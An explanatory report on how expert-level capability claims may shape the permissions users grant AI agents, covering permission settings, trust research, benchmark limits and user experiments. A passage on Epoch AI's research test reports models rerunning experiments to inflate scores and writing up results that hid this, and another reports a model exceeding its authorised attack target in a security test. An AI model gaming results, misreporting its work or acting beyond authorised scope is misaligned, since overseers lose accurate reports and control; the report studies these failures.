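# How expert-level capability claims shape how much authority users delegate to AI agents

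## What does it mean to give an AI agent authority?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through tools, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Somebody has to decide which of those actions it may take. Companies that sell agents publicly describe the underlying models through slogans, product names, benchmark scores and rankings. A capability claim is any such public statement of what a model can do, and an expert-level claim is one that compares the model with a trained human professional. The people who read or hear about these claims often also decide what an agent may do on their computers and accounts. Whether the claims affect those decisions has to be tested, and few studies have traced the full path from claim to decision.

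The decision to give an agent authority is usually small and quick. Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug. After changing a few lines, the agent asks to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`, and the programmer sees up to four options. They can refuse, allow the command once, or allow it and choose "don't ask again" for commands that begin with `npm test`. They can also allow it and switch the whole session to "auto mode", which stops routine questions. According to Anthropic's documentation, "don't ask again" saves a rule in a settings file that applies to every later session on that project. But permission to edit files lapses when the session ends.

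An approval prompt is a request that the user allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it. Auto-approve is a setting that lets actions go ahead without asking the user, whether it covers one command or nearly everything. Claude Code's auto mode is a form of auto-approve in which a second model, called a classifier, screens actions and blocks some of them instead of the user deciding. Claude Code also has a "bypass permissions" mode, which removes the classifier and almost all the prompts. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated machines where the agent can do no damage.

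Permission rules that look similar can grant very different amounts of authority. A rule for `git log *` lets the agent read a project's history, while a rule for `git *` lets it run every command of the version-control program git, including those that discard or publish work. Rules also match the text of a command, not its effects. `npm test` runs whatever script the project defines as its tests, and an agent with permission to edit files may be able to change that script. A user who clicks "don't ask again" for `npm test` has therefore allowed slightly more than running the current tests.

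Delegation means handing an agent a task together with the authority to carry it out. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that the user also hands over discretion. An instruction such as "fix a piece of code" leaves the agent to interpret the job, choose the steps and decide what to report back. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) includes responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation, so splitting a job into parts and passing them on does not by itself count as delegation.

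### What an agent may touch, and what it may do unasked

An agent's authority consists of its scope, meaning the files, networks and accounts it may act on, and how much it may do within that scope without asking. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate setting for each, called "sandbox mode" and "approval policy", and users can combine the two in different ways. The combinations below come from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

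| Codex setting | What the agent may do unasked | When it must ask |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only, ask on request | Read files and answer questions | Before edits, commands or network use |
| Read-only, never ask | Read files | Never; it can do nothing else |
| Workspace write, ask on request | Read, edit and run commands in the project folder | Before edits outside the folder or network use |
| Full access | Anything; no sandbox | Never |

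The number of prompts an agent shows is a poor measure of how much authority a user has delegated. A read-only agent set never to ask shows no prompts but has hardly any authority, so its user has granted less than someone who approves forty prompts a day. Anthropic's *Permission modes* makes the same distinction between the mode, which determines whether the agent asks before an action, and the sandbox, which determines what the action can reach once it runs.

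How much a permission matters also depends on whether anyone can undo the result. Tomašev and colleagues contrast drafting an email with sending one, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database. They argue for stricter limits on the irreversible action in each pair.

Neither dimension captures what the user meant. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission decisions and then surveyed 115. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change a single project, but it changed others as well. The settings allowed those extra changes, although the request didn't cover them. Overreach is any action by an agent outside the scope its user authorised, whether or not it causes harm, and a request narrows that scope even where the settings do not. However, a request doesn't change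 the settings. Telling Claude Code in plain words to leave a folder alone affects what the model tries to do, but not what the permission software allows.

### Trust and reliance

Most of the vocabulary for the user's side comes from research on autopilots, plant controls and other automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is exposed to loss. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output or letting its action stand. A driver trusts a navigation app when they expect it to find the way, and relies on it when they take the turn it suggests.

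Calibrated trust matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. For example, a driver might follow a navigation app across a city but double-check it on farm tracks that its maps cover badly. Over-reliance is relying on a system more than its performance justifies, as when the driver follows a wrong direction into a field. Under-reliance is rejecting help that would have been good, as when the driver ignores a correct warning and gets stuck in traffic. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called these failures misuse and disuse, and attributed much disuse to false alarms.

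Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. For example, a driver sees a "road closed" sign but drives on because the app shows the road as open. Complacency is a failure of monitoring, as when the driver stops looking at signs. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links this failure to other tasks competing for attention. Lee and See describe a more serious case, in which the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

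Researchers do not use "trust" and "reliance" consistently. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* and found no agreed definition of appropriate trust. Some of the studies scored it by whether participants followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice, which measures reliance.

Trust and reliance don't always go together, and the difference matters for agents. Lee and See describe operators who trust an automated system but leave it off because they lack the time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. One of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed relied on an agent without much trust in it, letting it run with little monitoring and describing the method as crossing fingers and hoping. Granting an agent broad permission on one's machine is therefore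 not, by itself, evidence of thinking highly of the model.

### A chain of five links

The worry about expert-level claims is that they lead to harm through a sequence of steps:

1. A capability claim raises the user's belief in the model's competence.
2. The belief spreads to tasks that the claim did not cover.
3. The user grants the agent more authority.
4. The user checks less of what the agent does.
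5. The agent's errors do more damage.

Uncertainty compounds with each step in this chain. If each step followed from the one before in half of all cases, a claim would lead to extra damage about one time in 32. Good evidence that claims impress people is therefore only weak evidence that claims cause harm. The later steps can also happen without the earlier ones, since an overly permissive setting is dangerous whatever led to it.

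A claim can begin the sequence only if people believe it. Tomašev and colleagues write that a person who delegates well needs either an accurate picture of how the system performs or a source that presents its capabilities in readable form. For many users, the nearest thing to such a source is probably a launch post or a leaderboard. Lee and See likewise include reputation and gossip among the things that shape trust before any direct contact. If users discount the claims as advertising, people who have read one would rate the model no higher than people who have not, and that finding would be evidence against the sequence. Weaker evidence against it would be an effect that appears on the first day and is gone after a week of use.

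Whether belief then spreads to other tasks depends on what Lee and See call functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust attaches to particular functions of a system rather than to the system as a whole. A user with low specificity hears that a model has beaten professional programmers at contest problems and concludes that it will also know which files are safe to delete. A user who raised their estimate only for contest problems would have no new reason to trust the model with deleting files. If skill at contest problems did predict skill at judging which files to delete, the user who generalised would be right. The wider belief misleads people only where competence is uneven, with expert performance on some tasks and failure on others that people find no harder.

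Users who believe a model is competent may not give it more authority. A user can think a model is brilliant and still deny it access to the company's passwords, because a mistake there would do too much harm or because the data would leave the company. Most of the survey respondents in Salerno and colleagues' study said they would never give an agent sensitive data. Evidence against the idea that belief in a model's competence leads users to give it authority would include two groups who hold different beliefs about a model but give it the same permissions, or users who expand a model's permissions while their beliefs about it stay the same.

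On checking, Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision where direct observation is impractical, and an agent that works for an hour across dozens of files is hard to observe directly. But fewer prompts do not have to mean fewer checks. Claude Code has a mode that approves file edits automatically, meant for people who would rather read all the changes together afterwards, and about half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they check the result once the agent has finished. If users with permissive settings simply move their checking to the end and catch as much there, the link from authority to weaker supervision fails. (A check at the end does nothing about an email the agent has already sent.)

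The amount of damage an agent can do depends heavily on the scope of its authority. An agent with complete freedom inside a disposable, sealed-off container can damage only that container. Broader authority might also do no net harm if better models made far fewer errors, or if an automated reviewer stopped more bad actions than the user would have. Anthropic reports that its reviewer did so in its own tests of auto mode. A study of 73 experienced users by Mittal and colleagues gives a reason to expect net harm instead. Participants considered the failures they rated as more severe harder to notice. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements, but if they are accurate, a tired or hurried check will tend to miss the failures that matter most.

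### Other reasons to say yes

Users also give agents more authority for reasons unrelated to what a company has said about its model. The most obvious is convenience. The interviewee with the crossed fingers also complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster, a complaint someone could make without thinking highly of the agent.

Approval fatigue is a related explanation. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term for what happens when prompts keep coming and people stop paying close attention to them. If convenience alone were the cause, users would look for a way round the prompts on their first day, whereas fatigue would make their approvals faster and less careful as the prompts pile up. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers not to read a long run of approvals as a settled preference, since it may reflect only habit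 or a deadline.

Product defaults can raise an agent's authority without any decision by the user. Starting August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its main subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Subscribers who had never touched the setting then gave the agent more freedom, even if their opinion of the model had not changed. Capability claims still played a part, because Anthropic justified the change with test results for its classifier. It also said that auto mode makes it more practical to leave models built for long-running work alone for hours. A company's confidence in its own models may therefore increase the authority all users give its agents without changing what those users believe, and an experiment on users would not detect this.

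Employers can also decide how much authority an agent gets. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to the same announcement. Deadlines can add pressure too. One interviewee told Salerno and colleagues that, with three hours to deliver some work, they tested and shipped the code without reading any of it. Parasuraman and Riley used the term "automation abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people left in charge of it.

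Good past experience is the hardest of these explanations to separate from the effect of capability claims, because both work through belief in competence. Two of the interviewees watched their agents less closely after several reliable runs, which is consistent with calibrated trust, provided the next task resembles the earlier ones. An impressive claim can also lead to wider permissions and less checking. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents who answered the permission questions said they were more likely to grant a permission when they trusted the tool or vendor. But that answer option combined trust from experience with trust from reputation, so it doesn't distinguish users who had a year of clean runs from those who had only read a benchmark table. To tell the two apart, researchers would need a survey that asks about each separately, or an experiment that gives new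 users different claims about the same agent and records what they let it do.

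## What do expert-level claims cover, and where does the competence stop?

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-3 was like a high school student, GPT-4 was perhaps like a college student, and GPT-5 was "a legitimate Ph.D-level expert in anything, any area you need". This is an expert-level claim in its broadest form, with no task, test or error rate attached. Taken literally, it covers more than any PhD does, because a doctorate certifies deep knowledge of one narrow subject.

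Five days after the launch, *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?* (Smith, 2025) reported that many users were unimpressed. They complained that GPT-5 was "cold" or "blunt", that its refusal policies were stricter, and that OpenAI had hidden older models they liked, a change the company soon reversed. These complaints are about tone, policy and access to older models, so they don't bear on expertise. Simple mistakes also get attention after launches. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) began its collection of easy questions with widely shared posts on X and Reddit that showed new models getting something elementary wrong. But neither a screenshot of a mistake nor Altman's slogan shows how often a model is wrong.

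### How a launch page makes the comparison in 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, OpenAI calls Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and says it can handle the most demanding professional work. The page mentions no academic degrees, and its explicit comparisons with people come mostly from outsiders whom OpenAI quotes. An executive at Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, writes that Astra approaches legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation writes that it effectively reached human parity on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar game-like environments. The page's 40 rows of benchmark scores compare Astra with up to five other AI models but not with humans.

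Each score describes a model in a particular set-up, and the set-up can matter a lot. Part of the set-up is the harness, the software that passes a model its tasks and carries information from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. OpenAI uses 99.9% as its headline figure and explains the harness in a footnote. According to another note, every score is the highest the model achieved at any effort setting, so a user on a faster setting may get a weaker model than the scores suggest.

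Success rates also depend on how many attempts the agent is allowed. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse-engineering software, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. The higher figure is useful to someone who can check each attempt and keep the one that worked, but not when a failed attempt can't be undone, as when an agent deletes the wrong folder.

OpenAI links its claims directly to delegation, writing that users "can delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". This comes close to asking users to give the model more authority. OpenAI supports the statement with a test of whether the model goes beyond its authorised scope. That is more relevant evidence than an exam score, although OpenAI designed and ran the test and also sells the model.

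### Where models do match experts

On some well-defined tasks, the comparison with experts is accurate. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), most of them university physicists, collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. They gave each problem to five agents without hints and compared the final answers with the specialists' own. GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

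Astra did better than it first seemed. When the group asked the specialists about several answers that had been marked wrong, the errors turned out to be in the specialists' solutions. The problems span fields from fluid flow to black holes, and Chandra and colleagues doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. For this kind of work, "expert in any area you need" is therefore close to literally true.

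The group also says it did not test the work a physicist must do before calculating anything, which is to construct a theory, decide which questions to ask of it and turn those questions into calculations. In their experience, which they can't quantify, current agents have poor judgment about which problems to work on and are not good at switching to an easier related question when the original one proves too hard. The 98% is uncertain because they ran each agent only once per problem and used only 50 problems. A standard 95% confidence interval for that sample size runs from about 90% to nearly 100%.

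Results in mathematics are similar. Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of very hard problems run by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model reached 38% on the original version of the tier. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems, which could give its models an advantage. However, the earlier model did better on the problems OpenAI could not see (55%) than on the ones it could (25%). The sample is too small for this difference to mean much, but leaked answers would produce the opposite pattern.

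A June revision corrected 12 of the Tier 4 problems and removed 7, according to the changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Other benchmarks have flaws too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that of the eight benchmarks Epoch AI had most recently reviewed, it could verify one, judged three flawed and lacked the information to grade the other four.

Astra's near-perfect Tier 4 score also doesn't carry over to every hard problem in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave AI models 68 problems that were unsolved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem, and Astra scored 3%. That isn't a failure by human standards, since mathematicians hadn't solved the problems either, but it shows that a model can score near 100% on one set of research-level problems and near zero on another.

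### One right answer and sixteen

Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer with common sense, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. The group then asked how often a model would answer all four versions of a question correctly, four times each. The same five models averaged 86% on that measure.

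| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

These figures, from Kelly and colleagues, are for the highest effort setting tested on each model. Effort made a large difference for some models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 managed all sixteen in 68% of families at its highest setting and in 35% at a low one.

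These results don't show that people are more reliable. Volunteers without calculators or web search got 91% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models did on a single try, and nobody tested the volunteers sixteen times. Kelly and colleagues also kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had gotten wrong, so the error rates are higher than users would see in practice.

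Models and people struggle with different things, which is the more useful finding for delegation. The volunteers did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. The models did badly at counting objects and reading text in images, which were among the easiest tasks for the volunteers. Across 19 types of question, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so the types that were easier for people tended to be harder for models. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant while rarely missing the other three. These uneven results undermine the natural assumption that anyone who can do a hard task can also do an easy one.

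About 8% of the wrong answers came from models answering a familiar version of a question and missing the changed detail, for instance by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition was different. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on one of the expert-level physics problems, using starting data from a published paper instead of the data the question specified. A user who tells an agent "same as last month, but leave the archive alone" is also changing one detail of a familiar task, although neither study tested instructions about permissions.

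### Small error rates over long tasks

An agent's task usually consists of many steps, and a small chance of error at each one adds up. If every step has to be right and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps without an error is *pⁿ*. For a 50-step task, that chance is about 60% when each step succeeds 99% of the time, and about 95% when each succeeds 99.9% of the time.

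Fifty steps is an ordinary length for a run. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark in which agents carry out physics research from start to finish, GPT-6 Astra took a median of 61 steps at its highest effort setting, and one run in twenty took 335 or more. The table applies the formula to those lengths. The reliability figures are illustrative because nobody has measured Astra's reliability per step.

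| Reliability per step | 50 steps | 61 steps | 335 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 60.5% | 54.2% | 3.4% |
| 99.9% | 95.1% | 94.1% | 71.5% |
| 99.99% | 99.5% | 99.4% | 96.7% |

A test of a few dozen problems is too short to show which row an agent belongs in. Tier 4 has 41 problems left after the revision. An agent with 99% accuracy would get them all right about two-thirds of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would do so 96% of the time. Both would look like experts on a launch page, but over 335 steps the first would almost always make a mistake, while the second would usually make none.

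The formula often underestimates an agent's chance of success, because steps are not independent and agents can fix many errors by running tests, reading error messages and trying again. Suppose an agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but notices and repairs nine out of ten of those errors. Its effective error rate is then one in a thousand, and its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 60% to 95%. But self-correction only works for errors that the agent notices and can undo.

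Errors also cluster on particular questions. In Kelly and colleagues' test, models that were right 97% of the time would have got all sixteen answers right in about 61% of families if their errors had been independent. They did so in 86%, largely because a model that fails a question tends to fail it repeatedly and get the others right. Retrying therefore helps little. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time with one try at each question and 97.9% with four.

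Early mistakes can also spread. In the physics test, the agent GLM made a sign error near the start of a set of linked problems, and the error carried through the rest. This doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because the first error already rules one out. But a single slip can produce a batch of wrong results that are consistent with one another, so a reviewer who looks for contradictions will find none.

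### Work without an answer key

Benchmarks mostly use tasks with answers that a program can check. Much of the work people would want to delegate has no such answer, and models score lower on it.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of one demanding task, inventing a new method for training AI models. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked for a technique that would beat a strong existing one. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at best 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its technique slowed training, and seems to have done so by copying older methods. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

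Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. Each had rerun nearly identical experiments until random variation produced a better score, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Someone who delegated this work because the model was an expert, and then relied on its report, would have ended up with a useless method and a false account of how well the method worked.

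This test compared the models with only one human invention. The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored higher on the same task, but the human method was probably in their training data, and they still fell short of it. The AI company Prime Intellect got better results with a narrower assignment, in which agents had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, though no run produced a fundamentally new method. When given a fixed metric to improve, the best agents can make real progress by combining known techniques.

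The gap is smaller on more ordinary work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65%. In November, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general ranking of capabilities, met the standard for an employee. Hong and colleagues suggest that models do better on benchmarks than on real work partly because companies sometimes train them with the benchmark in mind.

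The gap is closing quickly in at least some kinds of work. On the Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI can complete paid freelance projects from start to finish, the best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick still finds important areas where it falls well behind people, but writes that these gaps no longer consist of simple errors or invented facts. This is probably compatible with Kelly and colleagues' finding that the same model got about one in fifteen answers wrong on easy questions, since they looked for questions that models fail and Mollick used the model for ordinary projects. If Mollick is right, users will find the remaining gaps harder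 to predict from everyday experience.

### Advertised uses in the hands of beginners

Skilled evaluators judged the agents in all these tests. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, instead looked at what happens when beginners try the uses that companies advertise. They first reviewed the marketing of 102 products sold to general consumers as AI agents. The advertised uses fell into three groups: operating other software on the user's behalf, creating things such as slides and websites, and researching or recommending.

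They then watched 31 people attempt tasks from these groups on OpenAI's Operator and a competitor, Manus. Participants planned a three-day holiday, made slides for a ten-minute talk, or worked out how best to spend $2,000 on their own development. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

The participants generally finished the tasks, which the researchers had picked for being simple and doable, and most liked the products. But 14 of the 31 ran into at least one operational error, such as a website's bot defences blocking the agent. Operator tended to freeze when this happened, without showing an error message. Many participants didn't realise that anything had failed, and some blamed their own computer or their own ignorance. One saw Manus recommend courses that didn't exist. Another, whom Operator kept asking to log in to a slide-making site, complained, "I'm giving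 you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

Shome and colleagues trace most of users' difficulties to five barriers. Users couldn't tell what the agents were able to do, and the agents relied on users' trust before showing they were reliable, didn't adapt to how involved each person wanted to be, produced more text than people could follow, and failed to detect when they were stuck. An agent could have all five problems and still score well on a benchmark, because benchmarks give precise instructions and don't require a user to follow the agent's work.

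The evidence that claims affect how much authority users delegate is suggestive at most. The researchers treat the barriers as failures to meet the expectations that marketing sets, but they didn't compare people who had seen the marketing with people who hadn't. Even when impressed, some participants were cautious. One didn't want to give the agent their Google account details, and another said they would plan a trip by hand first and compare. Both products are also older than the models in the launch page and physics test, so error rates may have fallen since.

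### Skill and staying within bounds

An agent with a perfect score on a task might still ignore the limits its user set. Similarly, a skilled accountant might move money without asking, and an accounting exam wouldn't reveal it. Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug without touching the payments folder. A typical benchmark grades the agent by running the project's tests at the end. If they succeed, the agent passes whether it left the folder alone or rewrote half of it.

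Chandra and colleagues graded only the final number in each physics problem. They had to analyse the logs separately to check whether any agent had escaped the sealed environment where it was supposed to work offline, and they found no escapes. Epoch AI's researchers likewise found the rigged reruns by reading transcripts, after the scores alone had made the methods look better than they were.

More skill could make an agent either more or less likely to stay within its limits. A better model may understand more exactly what a user meant to forbid, but it may also find more ways round an obstacle. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on a test of attacking software, yet went beyond the authorised target about half the time in a separate test without its usual safeguards. Its successor Astra was more skilled and, by OpenAI's measurement, never did so. Buyers could not have inferred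 either result from the attack scores, so they need a separate measure of restraint.

Launch pages have begun to report such measurements, but only briefly. Of the 40 rows of scores for Astra, 6 are listed under alignment, and one of those 6 is about hallucination. Only one of the 6 includes results for another company's models, so they are of little help to a buyer choosing between vendors.

Some newer benchmarks test both whether agents can do the work and whether they follow the rules. ORGWorld puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays where they must handle changing responsibilities while following an organisation's rules. According to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. This completion rate is closer to what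 a user needs to know before giving an agent control of an account. But it doesn't distinguish an agent that couldn't do the work from one that did it by breaking a rule, and a user would want to limit the second agent's permissions much more tightly.

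## Does describing an AI as more capable change how people use it?

How an AI is described usually changes what people think of it before they use it, but has a smaller and less consistent effect on what they then do. Researchers have tested this with chatbots, AI systems that didn't exist and a car, keeping the system the same and varying what people were told about it. The experiments so far have not measured whether descriptions change the permissions people grant, which is the behaviour that matters most for agents.

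### One model, three descriptions

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. They had 162 people in the United States each work with a chatbot on three tasks: recreating a target image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms from given letters. The best entry in each task earned $10.

Participants first saw a landing page for a model. It gave the model's name, release year and knowledge cutoff, compared it with others from the same company, and scored it from 1 to 4 on reasoning, speed and creativity. The reasoning and creativity scores came from the model's rank on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' preferences. For a third of the participants, the page described the model they then used. Another third, the "oversold" group, read about a better model than the one that answered them,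 such as GPT-5 when they were using GPT-3.5. The remaining third, the "undersold" group, read about a worse one. The six models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, were all well behind the most capable models by the time the paper came out.

The experiment tests the first link in the chain, from claim to belief. Its claim ranks models only against one another, so it isn't an expert-level one. These were the average ratings after people had read the page and before they had typed anything:

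| Rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold | Oversold–undersold gap (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful and easy to use (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 | 0.43 |
| Intelligent (1–7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 | 0.66 |

The last column shows *d*, the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. A *d* of 0.66 means that the average oversold participant rated the model as more intelligent than about 75% of the undersold participants did. The share is about two-thirds for a *d* of 0.43. These are moderate effects, produced by a page that takes a minute to read.

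People given an accurate page, though, rated the AI's intelligence almost the same as people given an inflated one. The 0.13-point difference is well within what chance would produce in groups of 54. Most of the gap in ratings comes from the undersold group, who thought they had an old or weak model and rated it lower. So the experiment is better evidence that a modest description lowers expectations than that a grand one raises them.

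After participants used the model, the oversold group's ratings fell, the undersold group's rose, and the matched group's fell slightly. Ratings changed more when the mismatch between the page and the model was bigger. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap between the groups narrowed but did not close, although their main text gives no significance test for the remaining gap. Participants used the model in only one session, so it is unclear whether any gap would last through a week of use. The page affected frequent chatbot users no less than infrequent ones, but a sample of 162 participants is too small to rule out a modest difference.

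The paper's title comes from a further analysis of what changed participants' opinions of the model. Whether the model had met their expectations and whether they had become more confident working with it predicted if their opinion rose or fell, but the quality of the work they produced did not. The finding about expectations is less striking than it looks, because saying that a model exceeded expectations is nearly the same as saying that your opinion of it went up. The measure of quality was also noisy enough to hide a weak relationship. GPT-5 graded the work, and its scores correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with one another no better.

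### More copying, same quality

The description also seems to have changed how people worked, mainly on the acronym task. Oversold participants sent more messages, kept them shorter, left less time between them and tended to give orders. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and treated the task more as a joint effort. These differences were weak or absent on the image and job-application tasks. The acronym task was the most open-ended and always came last, so either its open-endedness or the time people had already spent with the model could explain why the effect was strongest there.

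Morabito and colleagues also compared each submission with the chatbot's own messages, using a similarity score on which 1 means identical text. Oversold participants' acronyms scored 0.32 and undersold participants' scored 0.17. The low scores don't mean much, because a chatbot's message can contain far more than the one acronym a participant takes from it. But people who expected a better model kept more of its output, and this difference is the closest the study comes to measuring reliance as behaviour.

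The oversold and undersold groups used different mixes of models, because nobody can be oversold on the best model in a family or undersold on the worst. Two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest models, and two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. The paper adjusts for this when it analyses ratings and quality, but its main text compares prompting and copying between whole groups. A weak model that keeps producing bad acronyms would provoke many short, impatient messages, whatever the landing page had said. Model weakness explains the copying less well, because people would normally rewrite bad acronyms more than good ones.

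Describing the AI as more capable had no statistically significant effect on the scores the work received (a standardised effect of 0.14, *p* = 0.28). The grading was noisy, so a small effect is still possible. Stronger models did lead to higher-scoring work (0.44).

That is not very reassuring about agents. Morabito and colleagues point out that when experiments ask people whether to take an AI's advice, misplaced trust leads directly to wrong answers. In their own tasks, the model produced the text however the user felt about it, so trust could change without affecting quality. An approval prompt is much closer to the advice experiments, because a user who wrongly clicks "allow" lets the action happen, and later steps may not correct it.

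### Toddlers, professionals and sham AI

Earlier experiments had found that descriptions can backfire. *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) asked people to plan a trip with a chatbot. It was described to each participant as "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. The last description comes close to an expert-level claim. Hired customer-support workers, not a chatbot, typed the replies from a fixed database of flights and hotels, without knowing which description the participant had read.

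Before the conversation, people who had read that the system was highly competent expected it to be more usable than did people who had read that it was less competent (3.10 out of 5, against 2.41). Afterwards, those who had read the low-competence descriptions, which likened the system to a toddler or teenager, rated it as more usable than the other group did. They were also more willing to keep using it (4.25 against 3.42). In a follow-up with five descriptions, willingness was highest when the system was described as a toddler (4.42) and lowest when it was described as a trained professional (3.35).

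A company would still have reason to describe its system as a professional. When Khadpe and colleagues showed 80 other people only the descriptions, those who read a competent one were far more interested in trying the system (2.95 against 1.50), even though such a description makes people harder to please once they use it. Among people who chatted with the system, an analysis of the words in the logs found no significant differences between the competence groups. People did have longer conversations with bots described as warm.

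This experiment included a group who read no description. Their expectations averaged 2.99, almost as high as the 3.10 of people who had read about a competent assistant. That matches the small difference between accurate and inflated pages in the 2026 study. In both cases, a flattering description barely raised people's expectations, while an unflattering one lowered them a lot. Claims may not matter much, or people may have already heard years of claims that influenced even the group who read no description. An experiment that adds one more claim can't show which explanation is right.

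In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) told some participants that an AI system would read their faces through a webcam and adjust the difficulty of word puzzles to suit them. No AI was used, and everyone got puzzles of the same difficulty. In the first experiment, with 369 people, those who believed they had AI support expected to do better. In the second, with 100, people rated their own performance higher when they thought the AI was helping. Error rates did not change significantly in either experiment.

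People with higher expectations solved more puzzles, but this may not be a placebo effect, since people who are good at word puzzles presumably also expect to do well at them. The experiments do show that a description can make people feel better supported than they are. Someone who felt this way while using an agent might check its work less and give it more authority. The experiments didn't test this, because participants had nothing to check and never had to accept or refuse anything the supposed AI did.

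### Machine, tool or companion

Other descriptions cover what kind of thing an AI is, but not how capable it is. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared three such descriptions, each given in a video of under five minutes. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools for particular jobs, and the third presented them as potential companions. In November 2024, 470 people without a background in computing watched one of the videos or none, then rated to what extent language models have each of 40 mental capacities, from remembering things to feeling tired.

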